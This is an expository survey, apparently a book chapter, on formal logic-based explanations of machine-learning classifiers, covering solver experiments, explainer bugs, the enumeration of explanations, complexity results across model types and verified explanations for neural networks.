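Ignatiev and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop in 2018 and published the results in early 2019. They used 12 datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and types of glass, with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 instances each. The neural networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. They set a limit of half an hour per dataset for explaining all its instances.

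The deletion algorithm succeeded on every dataset when it used a mixed-integer solver. Average times ranged from 0.06 to 0.85 seconds per explanation, and the slowest explanation took 2.75 seconds. The best SMT solver was slower on most datasets and ran out of time on one. The explanations were not especially short. They included 60.5% of the features on average, and all of them for some instances.

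Finding the smallest explanations took much longer and shortened them only a little. The mixed-integer solver could not finish three of the 12 datasets. On hepatitis data with 19 features, the average explanation shrank from 11.4 features to 9.4, but the average time rose from 0.06 seconds to 2.89 seconds.

The researchers also tried MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, and trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two digits apart. Computing an explanation took 53 seconds on average, and the explanations kept 64% of the pixels on average. The SMT solvers produced no explanation within an hour, and no solver found a smallest explanation in that time.

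On MNIST, the explanation also depended heavily on the order in which the algorithm tested the pixels. When it tested them from the top left to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct but did not help show why the digit looked like a 3. Testing the pixels far from the centre first gave a more sensible explanation. A user who does not know the order could easily mistake the position of the remaining pixels for a fact about the network.

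These networks were tiny even in 2018, and researchers have since relied on weaker guarantees and specialised verification programs for larger ones. For tree ensembles, however, exact explanations are now practical. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* reported that its method scales to forests of commonly used sizes. Izza and colleagues use a single encoding for random forests and boosted trees, and report that it often outperforms SMT-based methods on realistic models whose maximum tree depth ranges from three to eight levels.

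Much of the gain comes from reusing work between calls. Successive calls in the deletion algorithm share the same model and differ only in which features are fixed, so the MaxSAT solver stays loaded and reuses cores from earlier calls. In the talk slides *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) classes random forests and boosted trees as hard to explain in theory but manageable in practice, and neural and Bayesian networks as hard in both. His unfavourable assessment of neural networks is easier to believe because it counts against his own early work.

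### How a proved explanation can still be wrong

The solver proves a statement about the encoding, so the explanation can be false despite a correct proof if the encoding differs from the model that makes the decisions.

This mistake is easy to make with random forests. In the original version, each tree casts one vote. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, each tree gives a probability for every class and the forest averages them. Suppose two trees put the probability of approval at 55% and a third puts it at 10%. Majority voting would result in approval, but the average is 40%, so scikit-learn's forest predicts rejection. Applying an encoding of majority voting to a scikit-learn forest therefore explains a different model from the one in use. Izza and colleagues have encoded the averaged version, which they believe is the first such encoding in propositional logic.

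Ties also need care. Izza and colleagues let the lower-numbered class win a tie, so with two classes it needs at least half the votes, rounded up. Their printed shortcut for two classes rounds down instead. If refusal is the lower-numbered class, one vote from the lender's three trees would then be enough for a refusal, and A's explanation would grow to income, debt and job. This is probably a misprint, because their general formula is correct, but a program that used the shortcut would give explanations with superfluous features.

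Rounding can also make the solver and the network give different classes when two classes have almost equal scores. A deployed network computes with numbers of limited precision, while an SMT solver typically reasons about exact ones. Mixed-integer solvers also round, and by default they accept solutions that violate a constraint slightly, typically by around one millionth.

The solver's answer is easier to check when it returns a counterexample than when it reports that none exists. Anyone can run the deployed model on a counterexample and see whether the decision changes. If the solver reports that none exists, there is no specific input to test, and testing random inputs may expose an error but cannot rule one out.

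Explainers can also contain ordinary programming errors. *PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, describes a Python library of the same name that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025) and reported incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they examined. Some explanations did not guarantee the prediction, and others guaranteed it but were not minimal.

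PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admitted that the program mishandled ties between trees in forests with two classes and sometimes gave false explanations as a result. This was the only bug they admitted to, and they consider such cases infrequent. Version 1.1.1 addresses the reported bugs, according to PyXAI's *Release Notes*.

They attributed the many non-minimal sets to a difference in definitions. Their example is a model that approves a medicine for anyone over 5 who is either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the usual definition gives {age}, because being 25 guarantees approval. PyXAI works with the model's conditions instead, and returns "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The second includes vaccination, which the usual definition counts as redundant, but it also covers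 an unvaccinated 60-year-old.

The developers are right on this point, since a program should not be faulted for failing to meet a definition it never adopted. Their defence of some wrong contrastive explanations is weaker. They note that these disappear once PyXAI takes into account a "domain theory" specifying how the conditions are related, such as that nobody over 30 can be under 5. The rule p → q did the same for incomes. But a user who leaves the theory out still gets a wrong answer, and nothing in the explanation shows that it is wrong.

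A stronger remedy is to certify the explainer, as Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva did in 2023 for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. They proved the explanation algorithms correct in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and extracted working code from the proofs. For methods that depend on a SAT solver, the solver can also output its proof that no counterexample exists, which a much simpler program can check. Neither safeguard would reveal the mistake if the lender encoded majority voting for a forest that averages probabilities. To find that mistake, someone has to run the encoding and the deployed model on the same applicants, including some close to the thresholds, and compare the decisions.

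## Finding every explanation and choosing which to show

A correct explanation can still mislead an applicant who sees only that one. If the deletion algorithm happens to return sufficient income and low debt, A may conclude that the debt has to stay low and put off buying a car on credit, even though the stable job would have secured the loan with the extra debt.

The order of the tests can also keep a feature out of the explanation. The algorithm tests the first feature while all the others are still fixed, so it drops that feature unless the others can't guarantee the decision without it. For example, a lender who doesn't want to mention an applicant's age can test age first.

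Many decisions have far more than two explanations. Suppose a decision has 20 contrastive explanations, each a pair of features, and no two pairs overlap. By duality, picking one feature from each pair always gives an abductive explanation, so these 40 features produce 2²⁰ abductive explanations, more than a million.

### Listing them all

The usual method is based on MARCO, an algorithm that Mark Liffiton and Ammar Malik published in 2013 for listing minimal unsatisfiable subsets. A SAT solver picks a set of features to fix from the sets whose status is still unknown. The explainer then checks whether that set is sufficient by searching for a counterexample.

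- If it is sufficient, the explainer shrinks it to an abductive explanation. Every later proposal must leave out at least one feature of that explanation, because any set that contains all of them is already known to be sufficient.
- If it is not, the released features form a contrastive set. The explainer fixes more of them until only a contrastive explanation remains free. Every later proposal must include at least one feature of that explanation, because any set that misses them all is already known to be insufficient.

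For applicant A, a run can go as follows:

| Features proposed | Sufficient? | Explanation found | Later proposals must | Sets newly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | contrastive: {low debt, stable job} | include debt or job | 4 |
| debt | no | contrastive: {income} | include income | 6 |
| income, debt | yes | abductive: {income, low debt} | leave out income or debt | 4 |
| income, job | yes | abductive: {income, stable job} | leave out income or job | 2 |

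These four rounds cover all 16 sets. The SAT solver finds no set that meets every condition, so the list is complete. Each round finds a new explanation, so the number of rounds never exceeds the number of explanations, however many sets there are.

The order in which a program finds explanations depends on what the SAT solver happens to propose. Marques-Silva traces two runs on the same decision tree, one of which finds the abductive explanation last and the other first. This matters when a program runs out of time, because the search order again determines which explanations are on the partial list.

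For a decision tree, a program can read the contrastive explanations directly from the paths. For each path that leads to a different decision, it collects the set of features whose values in the instance conflict with the path. It then discards any set that contains another. The lender's tree has two paths to refusal. A conflicts with one on income and with the other on debt and the job, and those are A's two contrastive explanations. The abductive explanations follow by duality. With most other models, there may be too many contrastive explanations to list, and a program that had to list them all first might never reach an abductive one. MARCO avoids this problem by finding both kinds as it runs.

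### How many explanations real decisions have

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for every instance in six datasets, using boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a depth of three.

| Dataset | Prediction | Instances | Abductive explanations (average) | Contrastive explanations (average) | Seconds per instance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
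| Lending | loan turns out bad | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | reoffending after prison | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| Compas | reoffending | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| German | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | spam email | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |

On the Lending data, a decision often has only one or two explanations, but on the German credit data, a bank that shows an applicant one abductive explanation leaves out 58 others on average. These models were small, and the researchers cut the spam data to ten words per email to keep the task manageable.

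A long list can also reveal a flaw that no single explanation would show. In another experiment, the team trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes, and collected all the one-pixel contrastive explanations. Many of these pixels lay at the edge of the image. The program that made the fakes tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use them to identify fakes.

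### Does a feature occur in any explanation?

An auditor may need only an answer about one feature, such as age, rather than a list of every explanation. A program can check whether age is necessary by varying age alone. If age has few possible values, the program can run the model on each one. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) showed that necessity can be detected efficiently even in neural networks.

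Letting a whole group of features take any value shows whether the remaining features are enough to determine the decision. Marques-Silva describes a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. For a patient who is over five and lives in a rural area, the diagnosis has an abductive explanation that includes no symptoms. The tree therefore diagnoses meningitis in every such patient, including those with no symptoms.

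A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. Relevance is harder to test because the program has to search through sets of features as well as inputs. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, simplified the search by looking for a sufficient set that contains the feature and stops being sufficient without it. The set need not be minimal. Every abductive explanation inside it must contain the feature, since otherwise the set would still be sufficient when the feature was removed. For A, {income, job, guarantor} is sufficient and {income, guarantor} is not, so the job is relevant.

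A SAT solver proposes sets that contain the feature, and each failure narrows the later proposals, a technique called abstraction refinement. A search for the guarantor in A's explanations might run like this:

1. {guarantor} is insufficient, so later proposals must add something.
2. {income, guarantor} is insufficient, so they must include the debt or the job.
3. {income, debt, guarantor} is sufficient, but it is also sufficient without the guarantor. Later proposals must leave out income or the debt.
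4. {income, job, guarantor} fails in the same way, so they must leave out income or the job.
5. {debt, job, guarantor} is insufficient, so they must include income.

No set meets all these conditions, so the guarantor is irrelevant. The search tested five of the eight sets that contain it.

The alternative is to write the whole question as a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which adds "for every" and "there exists" to propositional logic, and pass it to a general QBF solver. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva compared the two approaches in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, using random forests trained on public datasets. Abstraction refinement was orders of magnitude faster and could handle much larger forests. Their forests decide by majority vote, so the results do not carry over directly to scikit-learn's forests, which average the trees' predictions.

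Even if an auditor finds that age is irrelevant to every decision, the model may still treat older applicants differently through a feature that is correlated with age, such as years at the current address.

### The smallest explanation, or the preferred one

When there are too many explanations to show, a lender can pick the smallest. The search that found one for A in three solver calls works like MARCO, except that each proposal must be as small as the conditions allow. A MaxSAT or integer programming solver generates the proposals. The first sufficient proposal is a smallest explanation, because every smaller set misses one of the contrastive explanations already found. Researchers call this the implicit hitting set method, because it can stop long before finding all the contrastive explanations.

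A's two abductive explanations each have two features, so the lender can't choose between them by size. It could instead ask which features A would rather hear about. If A is about to change jobs, an explanation based on debt is more useful. A program can follow such a preference by releasing the least wanted features first, or by giving each feature a weight and searching for the explanation with the lowest total weight. Junker designed QuickXplain for preferences of this kind. But A still does not learn that the other explanation exists, and if the lender sets the preferences, it can use them to hide age, though a relevance query would expose this.

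### Ranges instead of single values

An explanation that gives exact numbers applies to very few people. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start from an abductive explanation and replace each value with a set of values that contains it. The prediction must hold for every combination of values from these sets, and no set can be extended without losing this guarantee. For a category such as car colour, the algorithm tries adding one colour at a time. For a number, it moves the upper and lower limits outwards in steps.

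In one example, a student's score is the larger of two numbers: a project mark, and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz and 8 in the project gets a B whatever the other marks are. The widened explanation is "a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8", so the student can see that a bad quiz would have made no difference. The true upper limits are just below 6.67 and 9, but the method stops short of them because it widens the ranges in steps. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) avoids the steps by using an optimizer to compute each limit directly.

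The order of the search matters here too. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose monthly income exceeds their debt payments by at least €2,000, and an applicant earns €2,417 and pays €310. Widening the income range first gives "income of at least €2,310 and payments of at most €310", while widening the payment range first gives "income of at least €2,417 and payments of at most €417". Both explanations are correct, but neither covers someone who earns €3,000 and pays €800, whom the lender would also approve.

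One remedy is to search for the most general explanation, meaning one that covers as much of the input space as possible. Marques-Silva reports that MaxSAT solvers can now compute it. But the input space includes combinations that no real applicant has, so the explanation that covers the most space may not cover the most people. This remedy also doesn't help A, whose explanations are equally general, each covering four of the 16 possible applicants. Widening the range of values allowed for a feature adds nothing when the features are yes-or-no, because a range that includes both values is the same as leaving the feature out.

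### Counting how often each feature occurs

The lender could also summarise the whole list by giving the share of abductive explanations in which each feature occurs, known as formal feature attribution. For A, income scores 1, debt and the job score 0.5 each, and the guarantor scores 0. (Shapley values also give each feature a number, but they are not simple counts.)

Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, call this measure "unbiased". It is unbiased in that the search order cannot affect it once the list is complete, but it does depend on how the form divides up the facts. Suppose the lender replaces the job question with three questions, about contract, tenure and employer, and accepts a good answer to any of them. If A gives good answers to all three, there are four abductive explanations, and the score for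 low debt falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although low debt has the same effect on the decision as before.

The shares also don't show which features belong together. For an applicant with all four advantages, every feature would score 0.5 under the rule "income and low debt, or job and guarantor", and also under "income and job, or low debt and guarantor".

### Explaining automata that read sequences

Cuartas Granada and colleagues extended these methods from models that take a fixed list of features to finite automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. An automaton moves between a limited number of states as it reads, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. Programmers use automata to search text and to detect malicious network traffic.

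Each position in the sequence is a feature. In the basic version, releasing a position allows any single symbol there, so the length stays the same. A set of positions is sufficient if every sequence with the same symbols at those positions gets the same verdict. This is easy to check for an automaton in which each symbol leads from any given state to at most one next state, and the time to find one explanation grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the sequence.

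One of their automata accepts words such as "bccc" and "abcd" but rejects "accc". The rejection has two abductive explanations, positions {1, 2} and {1, 4}, and two contrastive ones, {1} and {2, 4}. The explanations of A's approval follow the same pattern, and the guarantor, like position 3 here, appears in none of them.

Experiments with a MARCO-style search covered network traffic rules, DNA sequences, mazes and randomly generated automata, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The largest automaton combined 98 traffic rules and had 30,590 states. On average there were 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations, and the completed searches took about 20 seconds. About a thousand maze problems ran out of time. Testing each position alone first often helped, because any position that can change the verdict by itself must be in every abductive explanation.

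The mazes also show how much the choice of summary matters. In one maze, the automaton rejects a 13-move path, and the rejection has eight abductive explanations. The smallest contains only the last move, a step to the right, because no valid 13-move path ends with that step. The last move occurs in only one of the eight explanations, so it scores 0.125. Move 11 occurs in five and has the highest score, 0.625, but does not guarantee rejection by itself.

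## How the cost depends on the kind of model

Before choosing a model, a lender that must explain every decision may want to know how much computation the explanations will take. It can use complexity theory to compare kinds of model by how fast that computation grows with the size of the model in the worst case.

The complexity class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Is this set sufficient?" is in coNP because a counterexample proves a "no". Another class, Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that would be in NP if programs could also call a perfect SAT solver and get each answer in a single step. Theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ is larger than both NP and coNP.

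| Model | One subset-minimal abductive explanation | A smallest abductive explanation | A smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Tree ensemble | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

(For the smallest explanations, the classes describe the yes-or-no version, "is there one with at most k features?")

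Most of the entries for trees and networks come from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020). The coNP-hard entries are hard because finding an explanation shows whether the model's output ever changes. If a model gives every input the same class, its only abductive explanation is the empty set. For a model that can represent any formula, knowing whether the output ever changes is enough to decide satisfiability.

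### Why trees are easy to explain, but not briefly

A set of features is sufficient for A's approval if fixing those features blocks both of the tree's paths to refusal. Fixing income blocks the path for insufficient income, and fixing the job blocks the path for high debt and an unstable job. Testing a set takes one pass over the paths, and the deletion algorithm makes one test per feature. With 1,000 leaves and 50 features, that is at most 50,000 path checks.

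A smallest contrastive explanation is just as easy, because it comes from the path to refusal that conflicts with A on the fewest features.

A smallest abductive explanation must block every path to refusal with as few features as possible, and one feature may block several paths. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding such an explanation is NP-hard by a reduction from the dominating set problem. In an example of that problem, a bank wants to open as few branches as possible in towns linked by one-way roads that all run south. Every town needs either its own branch or a direct road to a town that has one.

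We can turn this into a decision tree with one yes-or-no feature per town. The tree tests the towns from north to south and approves if every answer is yes. At the first no, it tests only the towns that the roads from there lead to, and refuses if those answers are all no too. Suppose we want to explain the decision for the instance in which every answer is yes. For each town, the path to refusal whose first no is at that town conflicts with the instance on that town and the towns its roads reach. A sufficient set must include at least one of these towns for every such path, which is exactly the bank's condition. A fast method for finding smallest explanations could therefore also be used to choose the bank's branches quickly.

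For a neural network, even testing whether one set of features guarantees the decision is hard. A ReLU unit can compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x) and "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), so networks can represent any propositional formula. Finding a smallest abductive explanation then involves two nested searches, one for a small set of features and one for an input that is a counterexample to it. The set must work for every input, and this pattern of "there is" followed by "for every" is typical of Σ₂ᵖ. A smallest contrastive explanation needs only one search, because running the network once on the changed input confirms that the decision changes.

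### Interpretable for which question?

People often call both decision trees and linear models interpretable, but which is easier to explain depends on the question. Suppose the lender gives two points for sufficient income, one for low debt and one for a stable job, and approves at three points. To find a smallest abductive explanation, a program fixes A's features from most points to fewest until changing the others cannot bring the total below three. It stops after income and one other feature. This greedy method finds a smallest explanation for every linear model in polynomial time, whereas the same task is NP-complete for decision trees.

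The order reverses if the lender asks how many of the possible applicants who share certain values with A would be approved. A tree's paths do not overlap, so a program can count the applicants on each path and add up the results. For linear models, Barceló and colleagues showed that the count is #P-complete. (#P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem.) The difficulty comes from weights with many digits, so the count is fast when the weights are small whole-number points, as on an ordinary scorecard.

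Decisions made by short if-then rules can be hard to explain. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who fits at least one rule on a list and approves everyone else. Deciding whether anyone can be approved is then a satisfiability problem. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, proved that finding even one subset-minimal abductive explanation for such a rule set is coNP-hard, even when rule length is bounded. Three conditions per rule are enough to make the task hard, but with at most two it takes polynomial time.

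"Interpretable" here refers to how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model. Barceló and colleagues do not present it as a definition of what people can understand, and it would be a poor one, because a decision tree with 10,000 leaves still takes little computation to explain, although nobody could understand the whole tree.

### Few trees, additive scores and nearest neighbours

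An input to a forest ends in one leaf of each tree. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, and a program can go through them all. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, conclude that when the number of trees is fixed, a program can check a sufficient set, find a smallest contrastive explanation or find one subset-minimal abductive explanation in polynomial time. Finding a smallest abductive explanation remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree.

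Smaller trees alone do not help, because the problems stay hard for large ensembles even when the size of each tree is held constant. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This is reasonable advice, since three trees of 100 leaves have a million combinations of leaves, while 100 trees of eight leaves have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. However, a lender that wants a forest's accuracy will rarely accept only three trees.

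A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, k is the parameter and the exponent c does not depend on k. Ordyniak and colleagues found such algorithms when both the number and the size of the trees are parameters. When only the number of trees is the parameter, the problems are W[1]-hard, meaning at least as hard as k-Clique (or its complement), which asks whether a graph has k points that are all linked to each other. Nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm for k-Clique, so no known algorithm for these problems keeps the number of trees out of the exponent.

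Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. Bassan and colleagues showed that checking a sufficient set is already coNP-complete for two linear models. Their proof uses subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of finding numbers that add up to an exact target. Two linear models can express such a target together. If one accepts totals of at least 1,000, the other accepts totals of at most 1,000, and both must accept, the pair accepts only totals of exactly 1,000.

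Additive models score each feature separately and add up the scores. Suppose A is four points above the threshold, and a change could lower the score by at most five points for income, two for debt and one for the job. Holding income fixed is enough to keep A approved, because changes to the other two features can remove only three points. Changing income alone is also enough to get A refused. Ranking features by their largest possible loss therefore gives both kinds of smallest explanation.

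The remaining work is to find those largest losses. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), this takes polynomial time if every feature has a short, fixed list of values, or if the scores are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. If the scores come from neural networks or boosted trees that take arbitrary numbers as input, finding a smallest contrastive explanation is NP-complete again. A lender can avoid this by sorting incomes into bands before training. These results cover models in which each score depends on one feature. Many additive models also score pairs of features, and how much computation it takes to explain those is an open question.

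A nearest-neighbour classifier stores past cases and gives a new applicant the decision of the most similar one. Pablo Barceló and others studied how to explain such classifiers in a 2025 paper. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no features and a single neighbour, there is a quick test of whether a set of fixed features is sufficient for an approval. The test copies the values of each stored refusal, in turn, into the free features and runs the classifier. No other values would bring the input closer to that refusal relative to the stored approvals, so if none of the copies is refused, the set is sufficient. With 1,000 stored refusals, the test takes 1,000 runs. It fails if several neighbours vote, because a counterexample may then have to be close to two refusals at once.

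### When overall behaviour is easier to explain than one decision

An auditor may want to know which features drive the lender's decisions in general. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this can be easier to compute than the reasons for a single decision. To explain one applicant's decision, they score a set of features by the chance that a random applicant with the same values on those features gets the same decision. To explain the decisions in general, they average that score over all applicants. An explanation is a minimal set of features whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

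A score is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it. The score for one applicant is not monotone. If all 16 possible applicants are equally likely, someone who shares B's sufficient income is approved with probability 3/4. Someone who also shares B's unstable job is approved with probability only 1/2. The extra fact is true of B, but it points towards refusal. Averaged over all applicants, such losses never outweigh the gains, as when the job is added to different sets under the loan rule:

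| Features already included | Average score before | After adding the job | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.031 |
| income | 0.813 | 0.875 | 0.063 |
| income, debt | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

The gain also grows as the set grows, which makes the score supermodular. Here the job matters most once income and debt are known.

For contrastive explanations, the score is the chance that the decision differs when the chosen features are redrawn and the rest stay fixed. Redrawing the job alone adds 0.125 to the average score. It adds 0.063 if debt is already being redrawn, and 0.031 if both debt and income are. A score whose gains shrink in this way is submodular. Bassan and colleagues proved that the average scores for sufficient and contrastive explanations are monotone for every distribution. They also proved that, when the features are independent, the average is supermodular for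 sufficient explanations and submodular for contrastive ones.

The deletion algorithm works because of monotonicity, which guarantees that if no single feature can be removed, no group can be removed either. With a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm drops the guarantor, the job and the debt, and keeps income, which scores 0.813 alone. The guarantee fails when explaining a single decision, and finding a subset-minimal set of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

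Submodularity lets a program find a small contrastive explanation by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the most useful one. The result is larger than the smallest possible explanation by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For sufficient sets, supermodularity gives a weaker bound that depends on how unevenly the gains from adding features grow. For explanations of a single decision, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

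The polynomial-time result for subset-minimal explanations of overall behaviour covers even neural networks if the distribution is a finite sample of applicants, because the program then only has to compare decisions within the sample. But if the form records income to the cent, hardly any two applicants share a value, so income alone appears to determine every decision. The auditor has to group incomes into bands first. The size bounds also assume that features are independent, which income and debt seldom are. An average also doesn't help an applicant like CK, who wanted to know about her own rating.

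"Global" explanations do not always have this advantage. Ordyniak and colleagues use the term for a list of values such that the model assigns a given class to every input that matches them. For decision trees and their ensembles, they found that computing these explanations is nearly as hard as explaining single decisions.

### What survived October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables or negated variables per clause, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, where c is some constant above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published AI-generated proofs that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power O(n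 log log n / √log n), times a polynomial. That exponent grows more slowly than n. Within about a month, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The new algorithm's running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and every entry in the table of models remains valid. The comparison between single decisions and overall behaviour also assumes only that P ≠ NP.

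The results on the number of trees are less secure because they assume that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm. ETH is a stronger assumption, according to lecture slides by Bläsius of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, so this one can hold without it. But ETH was a main reason to believe it. ETH also implied that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in time f(k)·nᵒ⁽ᵏ⁾, which roughly means that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to k. That bound has lost its support, and so has any similar bound for k trees derived from it.

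Bassan and colleagues describe the gap between explaining one tree and explaining an ensemble as exponential, but the assumption that P ≠ NP implies only that the gap is more than polynomial.

The refutation will not make explanation programs run faster. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own paper notes the refutation has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. With a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and the O notation omits a constant factor.

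Worst-case complexity classes are a poor guide to solver times. Tree ensembles and neural networks are in the same class in all three columns of the table, yet solvers can handle forests of realistic size and struggle with even small networks. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. A lender choosing between a forest and a network would learn more by training a small version of each and timing a solver on a few hundred real applications.

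## Explaining neural networks

Since 2019, exact explanations over the whole input space have not scaled beyond small neural networks, because solvers have to rule out too many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Researchers have therefore weakened the guarantee to require only that the prediction hold for inputs close to the instance being explained.

### Guarantees that hold nearby

A distance-restricted explanation adds one condition to the definition of a sufficient set. The user chooses a radius ε and a way to measure the distance ‖x − v‖ between an input x and the instance v. A set X of features is then sufficient within that radius if

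∀x: ((⋀ᵢ∈X xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = κ(v)

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel, so every free pixel can vary by up to ε. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that monotonicity and the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations still hold under this limit. The deletion algorithm and MARCO therefore work as before.

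An adversarial example is an input within ε of the instance that the network puts in a different class, and a network is robust at an instance if none exists. A set of features is sufficient if no adversarial example leaves those features unchanged, so an explainer can check a set by searching for one. Engineers already had fast tools for this search, called verifiers, which they enter in a regular competition. Huang and Marques-Silva need a verifier that lets the user fix some features, reports only real adversarial examples, and finds one whenever one exists. Verifiers with the last property are called complete. If a verifier runs out of time on a feature, the explainer keeps that feature, and the result is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

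The idea was tested with a verifier called Marabou on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has 300 ReLU units, about 15 times as many as exact methods could handle. But each has only five input features, so an explanation took five calls to the verifier, with a limit of 80 minutes per call. An image has hundreds or thousands of features, so explaining its classification would take many more calls.

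The radius can change the explanation completely. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone whose monthly income exceeds their debt payments by at least €2,000, so the applicant who earns €2,417 and pays €310 towards debt has €107 to spare.

| Each figure may change by up to | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| €50 | the empty set |
| €60 | {income}, {payments} |
| €110 | {income, payments} |

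If each figure can change by up to €50, the changes total at most €100, so the approval is safe with nothing fixed. At €60, the changes could total €120 and lose the loan, but fixing either figure prevents that. At €110, a change to one figure is enough to lose the loan, so both must stay fixed. A distance-restricted explanation gives a reason why no adversarial example exists within the radius, which is narrower than a reason why the applicant got the loan. The empty set at €50 therefore does not mean that income was irrelevant. A lender could justify a particular radius, for instance as the usual error in reported incomes. There is rarely such a justification for images, and researchers often reuse the radius from an earlier paper so that they can compare results.

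### Fewer and faster checks

*VeriX* (Wu, 2022) applied distance-restricted explanations to images. For a handwritten 2, the explanation contains the digit's white pixels and part of the black background, because changing that part might affect the prediction.

VeriX tests the pixels one at a time. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which improves on VeriX in three ways.

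- **Order:** They let each pixel vary by ε on its own and compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. If the bound stays high, the pixel probably matters little, so the program tries to free it early. This makes explanations smaller.
- **Batches:** The program tries to free half of the list with a single call, and splits that half again if the call fails. The order stays the same, so the explanation does too. If every pixel can go, two calls are enough. If every pixel must stay, 784 pixels need 1,567 calls, twice as many as testing them one by one.
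- **Rivals:** To confirm a prediction, the verifier must rule out every other class. It starts with the class that has the next-highest score, because a check that is going to fail will probably fail there.

Wu and colleagues report explanations 38% smaller on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, and 90% less computing time on the MNIST digits. They also found that the size of an explanation helps detect wrong predictions and images unlike the training data.

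### Freeing many features at once

VeriX+ still has to go through the features in some order. Testing every feature separately, on many processors at once, and then freeing all those that passed would be unsound, because features that can be freed individually can't always be freed together. Applicant A has low debt and a stable job, and either is enough to secure the loan, so both features pass when tested separately. But freeing both allows for an applicant with high debt and an unstable job, whom the lender declines.

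An algorithm can safely mark features as necessary in parallel, because if freeing a feature in addition to those already free produces a counterexample, freeing more features cannot remove that counterexample.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a safe way to free features in batches. Its program estimates how much each feature could contribute to a change of class, rather than only whether it could cause one alone.

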